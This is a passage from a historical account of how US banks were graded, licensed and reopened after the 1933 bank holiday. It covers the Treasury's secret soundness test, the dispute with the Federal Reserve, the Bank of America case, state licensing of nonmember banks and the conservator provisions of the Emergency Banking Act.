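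A test without figures also left room for influence. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter wrote at the time that individual banks put officials under "enormous political pressure" for licences, and that the officials coped by making themselves almost impossible to reach. Awalt says he knew of no bank that opened because of pressure. Jaremski and colleagues compared the balance sheets of banks across the country with their reopening dates. They found that larger banks and banks with more reserves and capital were more likely to reopen quickly, as they should under a reasonable test. They also conclude that regulators opened some weak banks early for other reasons, such as restarting payments or satisfying their political superiors. Opening a weak bank to restart payments was not necessarily an abuse, since part of the plan was to provide every community with a bank, but this was not the reason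 Roosevelt gave on the radio for reopening banks.

### Why officials kept the test secret

The Treasury published neither the classes nor the test. Soon after the Act passed, reports leaked that officials had already graded the banks, and bankers and depositors flooded the Treasury with calls and telegrams asking about their own banks. The Treasury did not tell them, because officials feared that any bank known to be below Class A would carry a stigma. Depositors who learned that their bank had just received a B were unlikely to wait patiently while it looked for capital.

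Roosevelt dealt with the same danger in his radio address. He told listeners that they were "by no means justified" in thinking that a bank that stayed shut on the first day would never open, and that a bank opening on a later day had exactly the same status as one opening on Monday. This fairly described the timetable, which set opening days by type of city, but it left out that officials had also sorted the banks by strength.

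The Treasury could have announced its standard without revealing any bank's grade, so keeping the standard secret is harder to defend than keeping the grades secret. Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's lawyer, gave the reason for it in a 1944 letter to Ballantine, which Fuller found and Dighe reprints in part. He asked what would have happened to public confidence if they had published "the formula finally adopted" for deciding which banks were sound.

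Wyatt probably thought the formula was too weak to reassure depositors if it were published. A depositor who heard that "sound" meant "not insolvent, on a generous valuation, and able to borrow" might well have withdrawn their money immediately. Depositors could also have applied the formula themselves, since Rand McNally's *Bankers Directory* printed the balance sheets of banks across the country. They would have had to guess the market value of the bonds and the quality of the loans, and a rumour based on a bad guess could have started a run on a healthy bank.

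Wyatt's letter shows that officials had a formula for deciding which banks should reopen, and his phrase "finally adopted" fits Awalt's account of a test that changed during the week. The economist Barrie Wigmore argued that there were no standards for this decision, which was one reason he thought the review could not have created much confidence. He was partly right, because the formula had no ratios or cut-off points and the Reserve Banks had to interpret it for themselves.

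William Silber, another economist, has similarly objected that only financially naive depositors would have believed the government could examine thousands of banks in a week. Dighe answers that the public had little way of knowing how thin the review was, and that neither *The Wall Street Journal* nor *Business Week* questioned it. This is a plausible defence of secrecy as a way to stop a panic. But it also means that public confidence rested partly on a mistaken idea of what officials had done, and that confidence might not have lasted if a large licensed bank had failed in the first week.

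Keeping the classes secret did not prevent the stigma that officials feared, because depositors could see when each bank opened and judged it by the date. Jaremski and colleagues found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. Publishing the classes might have helped some of the stronger banks that opened late for reasons unrelated to their condition. It would have made matters worse for banks wrongly put in Class B, because depositors would have seen the Treasury's mistaken rating in print.

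Bankers who were refused a licence had the strongest complaint, because they did not know what standard their bank had failed. They therefore had little idea whether to raise more capital, write off loans or find a more sympathetic appraiser. They also had no procedure for appealing against the refusal. The historian Elmus Wicker thought the policy questionable on both counts, but judged that it had worked.

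## Issuing the licences: who had to approve and which banks opened first

Banks that officials had put in Class A, the group fit to open at once, still needed a licence before they could do ordinary business. On Friday 10 March, the day after Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, Roosevelt signed an executive order setting out how member banks could get one. *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* reprints the text. A member bank, whether national or state, applied to the Secretary of the Treasury through its Reserve Bank, which forwarded the application to Washington. If the Secretary approved, the Reserve Bank issued the licence on his behalf. Nonmember banks applied to their state authorities.

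### Four recommendations for a national bank

Under the order, the Reserve Banks acted as the Secretary's agents, receiving applications and issuing licences "upon his instructions". The order did not require him to ask their opinion of a bank, but the Treasury added that requirement. According to Awalt, each national bank's reopening was based on recommendations from the chief national bank examiner in the district, an assistant in the Comptroller's office, Awalt himself and the Reserve Bank. Woodin then decided. State member banks had no national bank examiner, so the Reserve Bank's opinion must have mattered most for them.

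The first three of the four recommendations came from people who worked in the same organisation and relied largely on the same examination report, which made the check less thorough than four independent reviews would have been. If the examiner had misjudged a bank's loans, the two officials in Washington had little chance of noticing. The Reserve Bank could add its own knowledge of the bank's recent borrowing, and it was the only one of the four recommenders that would have to lend the bank money if depositors withdrew theirs.

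The licence was a printed form. A specimen from New York, in the Federal Reserve Board's *Banks reopened, suspended, placed in liquidation or on a restricted basis, etc* (1933), has blanks for the bank's name, its opening date and the places where it had offices. The licence permitted the bank's usual business except where the President or the Secretary had forbidden something. A licensed bank could not pay out gold without the Secretary's authority. It could deal in foreign exchange only for ordinary business, reasonable travel and contracts made before the holiday. It could not let customers withdraw currency to hoard it, and a Treasury regulation required it to refuse any withdrawal that it believed, in good faith, was for that purpose. The Secretary could revoke a licence at any time, in whole or in part, and had revoked six by the end of May.

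Some licences came with conditions. The Hamilton Trust Company of Paterson, New Jersey, a state member bank with $7.9 million of deposits, was still shut in late April when Woodin authorised the New York Reserve Bank to license it. The licence would take effect only after the company had sold new preferred stock for $1.5 million. When the Board's staff later asked about the bank, the Reserve Bank replied that investors had subscribed for much but not all of the stock, so the bank remained closed. In such cases the Reserve Bank learned first when a bank had met its conditions. According to a Federal Reserve Board memorandum of 31 May, the Comptroller's office did not always find out promptly.

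### The quarrel over the Reserve Banks' approval

Woodin and Awalt wanted each Reserve Bank to approve every member bank that opened in its district. Federal Reserve Board head Eugene Meyer and his advisers objected because they thought the decision was the Treasury's and the Reserve Banks should not share responsibility for it. Awalt admits that the disagreement looked silly, but a large amount of money depended on it.

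Title IV of the Emergency Banking Act allowed the Reserve Banks to lend more freely but did not oblige them to. Silber (2009) points out in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that a Reserve Bank could still turn down a bank's loans as too risky. The Treasury might therefore license a bank on Monday, and a cautious Reserve Bank might force it to close on Tuesday by refusing to lend. The danger was greatest for banks that qualified only because the Treasury had loosened its test, since many of them depended on being able to borrow.

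Awalt and Woodin saw approval as a way to prevent this. They reasoned that a Reserve Bank that had agreed to a reopening "would necessarily be forced to back it one hundred per cent". The pressure would come from embarrassment rather than law, because a Reserve Bank that let such a bank fail within days would be admitting that its recommendation had been wrong. That pressure would presumably weaken with time, since by the summer a Reserve Bank could fairly say that the bank's condition had changed.

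Awalt blames much of the bad feeling on two of Meyer's aides, Floyd Harrison and Chester Morrill. He calls them conscientious and brilliant, but says they checked everything that went to Meyer for anything that might embarrass him. When Woodin came to talk, they had a stenographer take down every word. Woodin resented this so much that he stopped going to the Board and sent Awalt instead. Awalt was just as irritated and made this plain, and eventually the stenographer stopped attending.

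Awalt gives one side of the dispute, and the Board had better reasons for caution than he allows. The Reserve Banks were corporations owned by their member banks, and they held the reserves of the whole system. On 3 March alone the New York Reserve Bank lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency, which left it about $250 million short of its legally required reserves. Meyer's aides could reasonably ask why an institution in that position should vouch for thousands of national banks that it neither examined nor had the final say over. Emanuel Goldenweiser, a member of the Board's staff who had helped plan the reopening, later judged the Reserve Banks more harshly. In a passage that Silber quotes, he describes them in March 1933 as "still under the spell of commercial banking practice" and worried about their own liquidity and solvency.

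On 11 March Treasury Secretary Woodin tried to address the fear of losses by telegraphing a statement from Roosevelt to George Harrison, the head of the New York Reserve Bank. Roosevelt accepted that the Reserve Banks would probably lose money on some of their emergency loans. He wrote that the federal government was obliged to reimburse them and that he would ask Congress to do so. The New York directors invited Ogden Mills, who had left office a week earlier, to read them the telegram and explain the discussions in Washington.

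Roosevelt had promised to ask Congress to cover the losses, but only Congress could commit the government to doing so. So on 12 March the directors resolved that, until the government was legally responsible for the losses, banks in their district should get licences only with the directors' approval, since the directors would carry "the principal burden" of looking after those banks.

The New York directors wanted a veto over the banks they would have to support, a power that Meyer had tried to keep the Reserve Banks from having to use, while the Treasury wanted a commitment to support the banks it had chosen. One rule could serve both purposes as long as the Reserve Bank and the Treasury agreed about a bank. Awalt reports that the Treasury won the argument, but he does not describe any procedure for cases in which a Reserve Bank said no.

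Silber credits the success of the reopening mostly to the lending arrangements, arguing that Title IV and the promise to cover losses amounted to complete deposit insurance for the reopened banks. The public did not know about the telegram, but on 13 March *The New York Times* reported that some bankers thought the Act guaranteed deposits "not officially but morally". Conti-Brown and Vanatta make a similar argument about the guarantee but object that Silber mostly ignores supervisors' part in it. The quarrel over approval supports their objection, because the people who would have to honour the guarantee were willing to do so only for screened banks, and in New York they insisted on doing some of the screening themselves.

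### Bank of America

Bank of America, in California, was the test case for the rule. It had more than $600 million in deposits, about a million depositors and 410 branches. Its deposits were roughly a fifth of the $2.86 billion held by all member banks in the San Francisco district, which covered the far West. It belonged to Transamerica, a holding company that owned bank shares along the Pacific coast. According to *Bank of America National Trust & Savings Association (San Francisco, CA)*, an entry in an online database of bank runs and failures, customers withdrew heavily from 27 February to 1 March after reading about bank closures in other states.

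In July 1932, an examiner wrote that the bank would be "in jeopardy" if economic conditions and its management both stayed as they were, and that its affiliates had problems of their own and could not be expected to help. By March 1933 conditions were worse, but Awalt relied on a newer examination report that had reached Washington. Dighe writes that this report showed the bank to be solvent, while Awalt himself wrote only that it "did not show the bank to be insolvent". Awalt gives no figures from the report, so we can't tell from his account how close the bank was to insolvency.

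A finding of "not insolvent" was enough to pass the test officials were using by then. Cash was the harder problem for Bank of America, because many of its assets would be slow to sell or collect. If customers had withdrawn a quarter of their deposits, the bank would have needed $150 million, as much currency as the New York Reserve Bank had lost on 3 March. Only the San Francisco Reserve Bank could supply that much, and its governor, John Calkins, did not want Bank of America to open, citing the July 1932 report.

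Awalt's second reason for wanting the bank open was that he thought keeping it shut would be disastrous for the economy from Chicago westwards. He adds that if it did not open, banks such as the Continental National of Chicago should not open either. He does not explain the comparison, but he may have meant that the Continental was in a similar condition, so a consistent standard would have closed both.

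He and Woodin took the matter to Roosevelt, who said that he knew nothing about the situation and that the decision was theirs. Roosevelt agreed that, if they felt so strongly, they should do their utmost to persuade Calkins to recommend the bank and stand by it. They returned to Woodin's office and telephoned Calkins in San Francisco at about six in the evening, Washington time, but he firmly refused. Raymond Moley, Roosevelt's adviser, joined them. California's two senators, William McAdoo and Hiram Johnson, waited in the outer office, where officials said they could promise nothing and that political pressure would not open the bank. At about two in the morning, Calkins gave in and agreed to recommend the bank.

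Dighe's account is shorter and ends differently. Woodin telephones Calkins, who says no to opening the bank. Woodin then asks whether Calkins is willing to take responsibility for keeping it closed. Calkins says no again, and Woodin replies, "Well, then, the bank will open."

In both accounts Calkins objected and the bank opened, but they differ on what he agreed to. Awalt says Calkins recommended the bank, which put him under the obligation to lend that the Treasury had fought for, while Dighe says he only declined to be the one who closed it. If Dighe's version is right, Calkins could have said afterwards that he had never approved the bank and owed it nothing special, and the Treasury would have opened the largest bank in the West without the commitment that Awalt considered essential.

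Awalt was in the room, which makes his account more credible, but he had insisted on the rule himself and had some reason to remember that it had held. The two accounts may describe the same conversation. Woodin's question would make sense at the end of eight hours of argument, and a tired official could easily have treated Calkins's retreat as a recommendation. In either case, the pressure was towards opening the bank. Woodin asked Calkins to take responsibility for the consequences of closing it, and nobody seems to have asked who would be responsible if it opened and then failed.

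A third story credits the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst. *Biography of a Bank*, Marquis James's history of Bank of America, states that the bank would not have opened without the intervention of the Hearst interests. Awalt calls this "absolutely incorrect" and writes that he never heard of any such intervention and that Roosevelt gave no hint of one. His denial is good evidence about what happened in Woodin's office, but weaker evidence about what Hearst's people may have said to Roosevelt or Calkins elsewhere. The senators outside the door show that influential Californians were taking an interest. Still, Awalt's determination to open the bank is enough to explain why it opened, even without Hearst's help.

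### Five thousand licences in five days

The Treasury licensed 5,077 member banks, about a thousand a day, between the order of Friday 10 March and the evening of Wednesday 15 March. At that rate, few banks got as much as eight hours of review, and Woodin must have approved most of them from lists.

The officials were close to exhaustion. Awalt usually got home at about seven in the morning, drank a hot toddy, slept for about an hour, showered and went back to the Treasury, while his wife kept telephone callers away. Woodin was already ill with a throat complaint. He left office at the end of the year and died in May 1934, and Moley believed the strain of that week contributed to his death.

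Officials also knew the evidence was thin. Moley recalled that Awalt's staff had to fill gaps in their records by telegraph and telephone. Walter Wyatt, the Board's lawyer, later said they could never be certain about a bank because they "couldn't be sure that the bank examiner knew what he was doing". Dighe quotes both men to support his view that officials cut many corners.

The Reserve Banks had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In Philadelphia, George Norris would have had less than four minutes for each of his 800 reports even if he had worked day and night all weekend. The list he drew up with a local bank president to save time weakened the procedure, because the Reserve Bank's recommendation was supposed to add a view from outside the Comptroller's office, and in Philadelphia that view came partly from a commercial banker's opinion of other local banks.

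By 29 March, 588 of the Philadelphia district's 688 member banks had licences, or 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent nationally. Norris's list therefore does not seem to have been extremely generous or severe overall, although it could still have been wrong about particular banks.

On Saturday 11 March, Awalt warned Roosevelt about promising on the radio to open only sound banks, with the quality of the file reviews in mind. Roosevelt replied firmly that they would open only sound banks. That settled what the public would hear, but the people reading the files had no more time or better information than before.

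### Which banks opened first

The same day, Roosevelt announced the timetable to the press. (Awalt puts the announcement on 10 March, but the official text has the later date.)

| Day | Where licensed banks could open |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 March | The twelve cities with a Reserve Bank |
| Tuesday 14 March | About 250 cities with a recognised clearing house |
| Wednesday 15 March and after | Everywhere else |

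The Treasury asked state authorities to let their sound nonmember banks open on the same schedule.

Roosevelt told the press that the delay was due to the time needed to get currency to the banks. The new notes had to go from the Reserve Banks to the clearing-house cities and then to smaller towns, and a bank that opened before its cash arrived might have had to turn depositors away. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing made its first delivery within twenty-four hours of receiving the order, and chartered planes carried some of the money.

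In Sunday's radio address, Roosevelt gave two more reasons for reopening the banks in stages. Banks needed time to apply for loans, and the government needed time for "common-sense check-ups". He said country banks would open on Wednesday "and succeeding days", subject to the government's physical ability to complete its survey. He was more candid than the press statement, which had blamed "technical difficulties", because he implied that officials were still deciding about the smaller banks the night before the first banks opened.

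Opening city banks first had another advantage, which Roosevelt did not mention. By Wednesday, a country bank could draw on the money it kept with a city bank, provided the city bank had a licence. But strong banks in small towns had to wait two days longer than weaker banks in Chicago or New York, and customers might wrongly take the delay as a bad sign.

The reopening went better than the planners had expected. Customers queued to deposit money, and the New York Reserve Bank took in $10 million more currency than it paid out on the first day. According to Silber, currency held by the public fell from $7.25 billion on 8 March to $6.98 billion a week later and $6.07 billion on 29 March. By then, people had returned two-thirds of what they had withdrawn in the month before the holiday. The banks hardly needed the new emergency notes. As a result, the promises that had caused so much trouble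 between the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were not seriously tested in March, and it remained unclear whether a Reserve Bank would have backed every bank it had recommended.

### How many banks reopened

The Federal Reserve Board's staff counted banks as they received licences. Their figures for member banks were reliable from the start, but those for nonmember banks were not substantially complete until 12 April.

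| Date in 1933 | Member banks with a licence | Member banks without one | Nonmember banks open without restrictions | Nonmember banks closed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 5,077 | 1,649 | No reliable count | No reliable count |
| 29 March | 5,387 | 1,307 | No reliable count | No reliable count |
| 12 April | – | – | 7,392 | 2,959 |
| 31 May | 5,536 | 1,163 | 8,043 | 2,245 |

The nonmember columns leave out mutual savings banks, which belong to their depositors and have no shareholders.

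Three-quarters of the member banks had licences by the evening of 15 March, but the number of licensed banks rose by only 459 in the next eleven weeks. The Treasury licensed 401 banks that had missed the first round and 84 that were either newly organised national banks or state banks that had just joined the Federal Reserve. Another 26 banks left the list through revocations, mergers and liquidations.

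Histories of the holiday differ widely on what share of banks reopened in the first week. *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2025) counts nearly 11,000 reopened banks out of more than 18,000 five days after the holiday ended, or about 60 per cent. Dighe gives 70 per cent in one place and roughly 50 per cent in another. Alongside the 50 per cent figure, he says that 1,070 banks made up 5 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 21,400. Half of that is 10,700, close to the count in *Fighting "Fear Itself"*. The two sources therefore seem to agree on how many banks reopened but not on the total number of banks. Dighe's larger total includes banks already in receivership, which had no prospect of opening that week. His 70 per cent is harder to explain, but it is close to the share that had reopened by the middle of April.

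Dighe writes that 1,417 member banks were still closed on 16 March, but that figure probably covers only national banks. The Board's staff had counted 1,649 member banks without licences the day before, of which 1,428 were national banks.

The choice of which banks to count matters even more for deposits. The Board's figures for 31 May put 91 per cent of deposits in unrestricted banks if one counts only the member and nonmember banks in the table, which is close to the 90 per cent of deposits or banking resources that writers often cite. Including the country's 578 mutual savings banks lowers the share to 76 per cent. These banks, mostly in New England, New York and Pennsylvania, held $9.8 billion in deposits, and about three-quarters of them were still limiting withdrawals. The limits were not necessarily a sign of weakness. The New York savings banks, for example, had planned to start requiring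 sixty days' notice of withdrawals on 3 March, before the national holiday.

The share of member banks with licences also varied widely by region. On 29 March, 7 per cent of member banks in the Dallas district lacked a licence, compared with 41 per cent in the Chicago district, which included most of Michigan and Iowa. Four weeks later, 92 of the 154 member banks in the Michigan part of the district were still waiting for a licence.

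## State banks outside the Federal Reserve

Roosevelt's order of 10 March left the nearly 11,000 nonmember banks to the states that had chartered them, and each state's banking authority could set its own rules for letting them reopen.

### Why Washington left these banks to the states

Woodin explained the decision that day in a telegram to every state's superintendent of banks, reprinted in *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency*. He wrote that neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve had enough information to consider applications from nonmember banks. Dighe adds that they had no jurisdiction over these banks, which was true of ordinary supervision. Lack of information was probably the bigger obstacle, though, because the President had just closed all of these banks under emergency powers, and the states were reopening them under his order.

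Awalt recalls that many officials involved thought it "a mistake" to hand these banks back, but that they knew too little about them to deal with them in the time available. At their normal pace, the Comptroller's examiners would have needed eleven months to visit every nonmember bank once, even if they had stopped examining national banks. Federal officials could have asked state examiners to wire in lists, as Awalt had asked his own chief examiners to do. But they would then have been issuing federal licences based on reports from examiners they did not supervise, who valued bonds by different rules.

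In his telegram, Woodin asked the states to follow the Treasury's general principle that only sound banks should resume all their usual business. No bank should reopen if it would "run the risk of being forced to close again" because it could not meet demands. He wrote that he expected superintendents to take this into consideration, but he gave them no test of soundness and did not ask them to report on the licences they issued. Two days later Roosevelt told radio listeners, with little basis, that he was confident the state banking departments would be as careful as the national government.

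Some institutions had no state supervisor. A Treasury regulation of 11 March allowed them to resume business the following Monday without approval.

### How the states decided

New York officials reviewed the state's nonmember banks the same weekend that the Treasury reviewed the member banks. Dighe judges from contemporary descriptions that the state officials worked just as feverishly. They kept to Woodin's timetable. On Wednesday 15 March, The Brooklyn Daily Eagle (1933) reported that state and federal banks on Long Island were reopening together, including small state banks such as the Bank of Syosset.

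New England shows how much the outcome depended on the state. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (1933) published lists of the banks that had reopened in its district. The list of 30 March gives these numbers for nonmember banks:

| State | Fully open | Open with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 62 | 0 |
| Connecticut, except Fairfield County | 50 | 2 |
| Maine | 25 | 0 |
| New Hampshire | 12 | 0 |
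| Rhode Island | 8 | 0 |
| Vermont | 0 | 32 |

The list leaves out banks that were still shut, so it does not show how many applicants each state turned down. Vermont still stands out. In Burlington, two national banks were fully open while two state-chartered trust companies were limiting withdrawals, and the same was true in Rutland. It is unlikely that all 32 Vermont banks were weaker than all 12 in neighboring New Hampshire. More likely, Vermont applied one rule to all its banks. If so, depositors there could not judge their own bank's condition from a restriction.

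Louisiana seems to have licensed nonmember banks late and in bulk. About sixty in the north of the state appear only in a supplement to the Dallas Reserve Bank's list, which covers changes up to 12 April and survives in the Federal Reserve Board's files. Some of the delay may have been in reporting.

This table uses the Board's figures for 31 May to compare state and federal decisions in the same part of the country. It gives the share of banks that were not fully open in five of the twelve Federal Reserve districts.

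| District | Member banks without a licence | Nonmember banks closed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 15% | 4% |
| Dallas | 5% | 5% |
| Kansas City | 10% | 20% |
| Boston | 15% | 25% |
| Chicago | 38% | 41% |
| Whole country | 17% | 22% |

Chicago was the worst district for both member and nonmember banks, and Dallas was among the best for both, which suggests that local conditions mattered a great deal regardless of who issued the licences. But in New York, the states approved nearly all their banks while the Treasury held back about one in seven. The nonmember banks there may have been stronger, or the states may have used an easier test.

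### Restricted reopening

Woodin's telegram let the states license a bank for normal business or allow it to open under whatever limits they thought wise. In a restricted reopening, customers could withdraw only part of the money they had in the bank when it closed. According to Jaremski and colleagues, about half the states permitted restricted reopenings. Several used them extensively, and many passed laws to allow them.

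Some limits on withdrawals began before the national holiday. Kansas had restricted withdrawals to 5 per cent of deposits. In New Jersey, a trust company wrote to its depositors on 21 February about a new state law on withdrawals. Case (1933), the chairman of the New York Reserve Bank, sent a copy of the letter to Eugene Meyer.

Massachusetts at first limited withdrawals to $10, for food, fuel and medicine, according to a *Boston Globe* report of 16 March that Jaremski and colleagues cite. Mahwah Museum's *This Day in History* (1933) reports that the banks in Ramsey and Allendale, New Jersey, had also let customers withdraw up to $10 for food and medicine during the holiday, under rules the Treasury suggested.

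The $10 limit is hard to reconcile with the Boston list, which shows no restricted banks in Massachusetts two weeks later. The state may have lifted the limit as it licensed each bank, or the list may have left out banks still under it. The list also omits the state's mutual savings banks. At the end of May, 288 of the 363 mutual savings banks in the Boston district were still limiting withdrawals, so some families could probably use their checking accounts freely but withdraw only part of their savings.

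In most cases a restricted bank could also accept new deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. To keep this money safe, a Treasury regulation of 6 March required the bank to hold it separately as cash, as a deposit at a Reserve Bank, or in US government securities.

Suppose a customer had $300 in a bank that reopened with a $10 withdrawal limit. She could take out $10 but not the other $290. If she then deposited $25 of wages, she could spend all of it, by cheque or in cash, because the bank could not use that money to repay old depositors or make loans.

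A fixed withdrawal limit was better for a poor household, while a percentage limit was better for a shop or factory with wages to pay. Under a $10 limit, a depositor with $50 in the bank could withdraw as much as one with $5,000. Under a 5 per cent limit, the first could withdraw $2.50 and the second $250.

The main benefit for the bank was that a run became impossible. If it owed $500,000 to 2,000 depositors, a single payment of $10 to each would total $20,000, or 4 per cent of its deposits, which it might be able to pay without selling any bonds. Its managers then had time to collect loans, look for capital or negotiate with depositors. The old depositors also shared the delay equally, regardless of who reached the counter first.

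But restricted banks were of little use to borrowers. States usually limited their lending as well, and a bank that held new deposits as the Treasury regulation required could not lend them out. Depositors could also wait months without learning how much of their money was left.

In a telegram that the Boston Reserve Bank circulated on 4 April, Treasury Secretary Woodin barred licensed member banks from using state laws that limited withdrawals, and he told the Reserve Banks to revoke the licence of any member bank that would not open fully. Unlicensed state member banks could still pay out up to 5 per cent of old deposits with their state's approval. The conservators running unlicensed national banks could also make part payments and accept new deposits.

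The difference was partly in how officials classified the banks. They might count a nonmember bank as open with restrictions but a member bank offering much the same service as unlicensed. In May the cashier of the San Francisco Reserve Bank complained that the printed lists of reopened banks seemed to discriminate against member banks, because they included restricted nonmember banks. He suggested either leaving those banks out or printing a separate list of restricted member and nonmember banks.

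### How many nonmember banks reopened

Jaremski and colleagues report that 64 per cent of nonmember banks were fully open by the end of March, compared with 81 per cent of member banks. They give the number of state banks that reopened with restrictions during March as almost 2,200 in one place and 1,685 in another. The lower figure comes from a description of their main data, which leave out private banks and some other institutions, so the two figures may cover different groups. Either way, between about a sixth and a fifth of nonmember banks were open with restrictions.

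By the Federal Reserve Board's counts, the share of nonmember banks that were fully open rose to 71 per cent by 12 April and 78 per cent by 31 May. The banks still closed or restricted at the end of May held 18 per cent of nonmember deposits.

### The Act of 24 March

A reopened nonmember bank could get less help than a member bank if its customers wanted cash, because Title IV of the Emergency Banking Act let only member banks borrow against any satisfactory asset. When people asked on 13 March how nonmember banks would get currency, Woodin named the RFC and two other sources. A nonmember bank could borrow from a Reserve Bank for up to 90 days against US government securities, as any company could. It could also pass its customers' loans to a member bank, which could endorse them and use them to borrow from the Reserve Bank.

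Neither route was much help to a solvent bank whose assets were mostly slow loans. It had few government securities to pledge, and a member bank that endorsed its loans would take on the risk of default.

Congress dealt with this gap in an Act that Roosevelt signed on 24 March. For up to a year, a nonmember bank could apply for a direct loan from its Reserve Bank on the same terms as a member bank borrowing under Title IV. The interest rate was at least one percentage point above the Reserve Bank's highest ordinary lending rate. The bank needed written approval from its state banking department and a statement that the department judged the bank sound. The Reserve Bank then had to approve the collateral and make "a thorough examination" of the bank, and it could still refuse the loan. While the loan was outstanding, the bank had to follow the rules for state member banks and keep the same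 reserves, but it did not have to buy Federal Reserve stock.

These conditions let the Reserve Banks check a state's opinion of a bank before relying on it to make a loan. But the Act came nine days after the main reopenings, and a thorough examination would have taken too long to help a bank during a run. The Act also did not require for nonmember banks anything like the Reserve Bank recommendation that Awalt and Woodin had insisted on for member banks, so a state could license a bank without knowing whether any Reserve Bank would lend to it.

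### Uneven standards and a national promise

Roosevelt's radio assurance that money was safer "in a reopened bank than under the mattress" applied to both state-licensed and federally licensed banks. But each of the 48 state authorities judged soundness by its own standard. Jaremski and colleagues note that most state banks faced fewer requirements and less frequent examinations than national banks, and that some states had lowered their requirements to help state banks compete. This record gave little reason to assume that every state would be as careful as the Treasury.

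The Board's staff counted 91 banks that had fully reopened and then closed or imposed restrictions by 31 May, and 83 of them were nonmembers. That was about one in a hundred reopened nonmember banks, compared with one in seven hundred member banks. Two of the 91 banks were in Paterson, New Jersey, where the Broadway Bank and Trust Company and the Franklin Trust Company limited withdrawals again before the end of March. Harrison (1933), the head of the New York Reserve Bank, then removed both from its list of fully open banks. In Maine, five of the 25 trust companies on the Boston list of 30 March were restricting withdrawals by 3 May.

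This large gap does not prove that the states were careless, because nonmember banks had also failed more often than member banks before the holiday and had less access to emergency loans. The 83 banks held $75.5 million in deposits, about 1.5 per cent of the total for fully open nonmember banks, so their troubles were unlikely to discredit Roosevelt's promise nationally.

States could also be too strict or too slow, which hurt customers of sound banks. Many small communities had no bank for months, according to Dighe, and small-town banks were mostly state-chartered. On 18 March *The Wall Street Journal* quoted the president of Sears, Roebuck, the retail and mail-order company, who complained that very few small-town banks were open and warned of "a continuing paralysis of business in the rural sections".

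## Conservators: repairing banks that could not open at once

On the evening of 15 March, 1,428 national banks still had no licence. Some were only waiting for officials to finish with their files, but others needed new capital or owed more than their assets were worth. Title II of the Emergency Banking Act, also called the Bank Conservation Act, let the Comptroller put these banks in the hands of conservators, officials who would preserve them while their depositors, shareholders and supervisors tried to arrange a rescue.

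### Why one depositor could stop a rescue

Before March 1933, a national bank that could not pay its depositors normally went to a receiver, who collected its loans, sold its other assets and paid depositors as the money came in. Only a few banks returned from receivership to their owners, so the town usually lost its bank. Quick sales also often brought in less than patient collection would have.

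Depositors could sometimes do better by accepting a smaller claim on a bank that stayed in business. But each deposit was a separate debt, which nobody could reduce without the depositor's consent. If everyone else at a failed bank agreed to take 70 cents on the dollar, a depositor with $1,000 who refused could still demand the full amount from the repaired bank, while a neighbour with the same deposit who had agreed got $700. Each depositor therefore had a reason to refuse and hope that the others would accept the loss. Consent was also hard to get from depositors who had moved away or never answered letters.

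Awalt had seen small minorities block rescues in this way. He thought a statute could borrow a principle from bankruptcy law, which let a majority of creditors accept a settlement that bound the rest. Walter Wyatt thought this would work and helped him draft the statute. It had no chance of passing Congress at the time, so Awalt locked the draft in his office and took it out again during the banking crisis.

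He says the drafters of the Emergency Banking Act copied Title II from this document in full. This explains how a law Congress passed in one day could contain such a detailed procedure. Awalt and Wyatt had designed the procedure for ordinary times, with a separate examination, plan and vote for each closed bank that came to the Comptroller, but in March 1933 more than a thousand banks needed it at once.

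### What a conservator could do

Under the Act as Congress passed it, the Comptroller could appoint a conservator whenever he thought this necessary to preserve a bank's assets for its depositors and other creditors, without first having to find the bank insolvent. Title II covered national banks and the District of Columbia banks that he supervised. An executive order of 18 March provided for conservators at state banks too.

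The conservator took possession of the bank's books, records and assets. He had all the powers of a receiver, and everyone with a claim on the bank had the same rights as in a receivership. But a receiver's job was to turn the bank's assets into cash, while a conservator looked after the bank until the Comptroller decided its future, and could hand it back to its directors.

The Comptroller also had to order an examination of each of these banks, with a report due "at the earliest practicable date". In March, officials had sorted the banks using reports that were months old, so for many unlicensed banks this was the first inspection since the panic.

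The conservator's expenses came out of the bank's assets ahead of every other claim, though the Act limited his salary to what the government paid its employees for similar work. Delay could therefore cost depositors money. If a conservator and his clerks cost $1,500 a month, eight months would use up $12,000, although interest on the bank's loans might cover some of this.

Title II treated money already in the bank differently from money that arrived later. The Comptroller could decide how much of the old deposits was safe to release and order the conservator to release it, and every depositor had to receive the same percentage. At a bank that owed $1,000,000, a release of $50,000 would let a family with $400 in its account withdraw $20.

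The Comptroller could also allow the conservator to accept new deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. The conservator had to keep this money in the same safe assets as a restricted bank. He could not use it to pay the bank's old debts, or to repay a later loan taken out to pay them. Without the ban on repaying such loans, a conservator could have borrowed to pay the old depositors and then repaid the lender with the new depositors' money.

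Some banks had started taking protected deposits under the Treasury's regulation of 6 March, before they had a conservator. On 16 March the Federal Reserve Board sent the New York Reserve Bank a telegram passing on advice from the Comptroller's office about these deposits. Customers could still withdraw them on demand after a conservator took over, the office advised, up to the value of the cash and other safe assets held against them.

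The protection for new deposits ended fifteen days after the conservator returned the bank to its directors. The deposits then became part of the bank's general funds, which it could use to make loans or pay old debts. Before handing the bank back, the conservator had to publish the date in a local newspaper and send a notice by registered mail to everyone who had made a new deposit. Customers who doubted that the bank was sound had at least fifteen days to withdraw their money.

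### Whose consent bound the rest

Section 207 dealt with the minority that had blocked earlier rescues. It applied to plans that, under existing law, already needed the consent of creditors, shareholders or both, and it reduced the amount of consent required:

- Where a plan needed the creditors' consent, those holding at least 75 per cent of the bank's total deposits and other liabilities had to agree in writing.
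- Where it needed the shareholders' consent, owners of at least two-thirds of the stock had to agree in writing.
- Where it needed both, it had to meet both thresholds.

The Comptroller also had to approve the plan as in the public interest and "fair and equitable" to depositors, other creditors and shareholders. Once the plan took effect, it bound all of them, including those who had voted against it or never replied.

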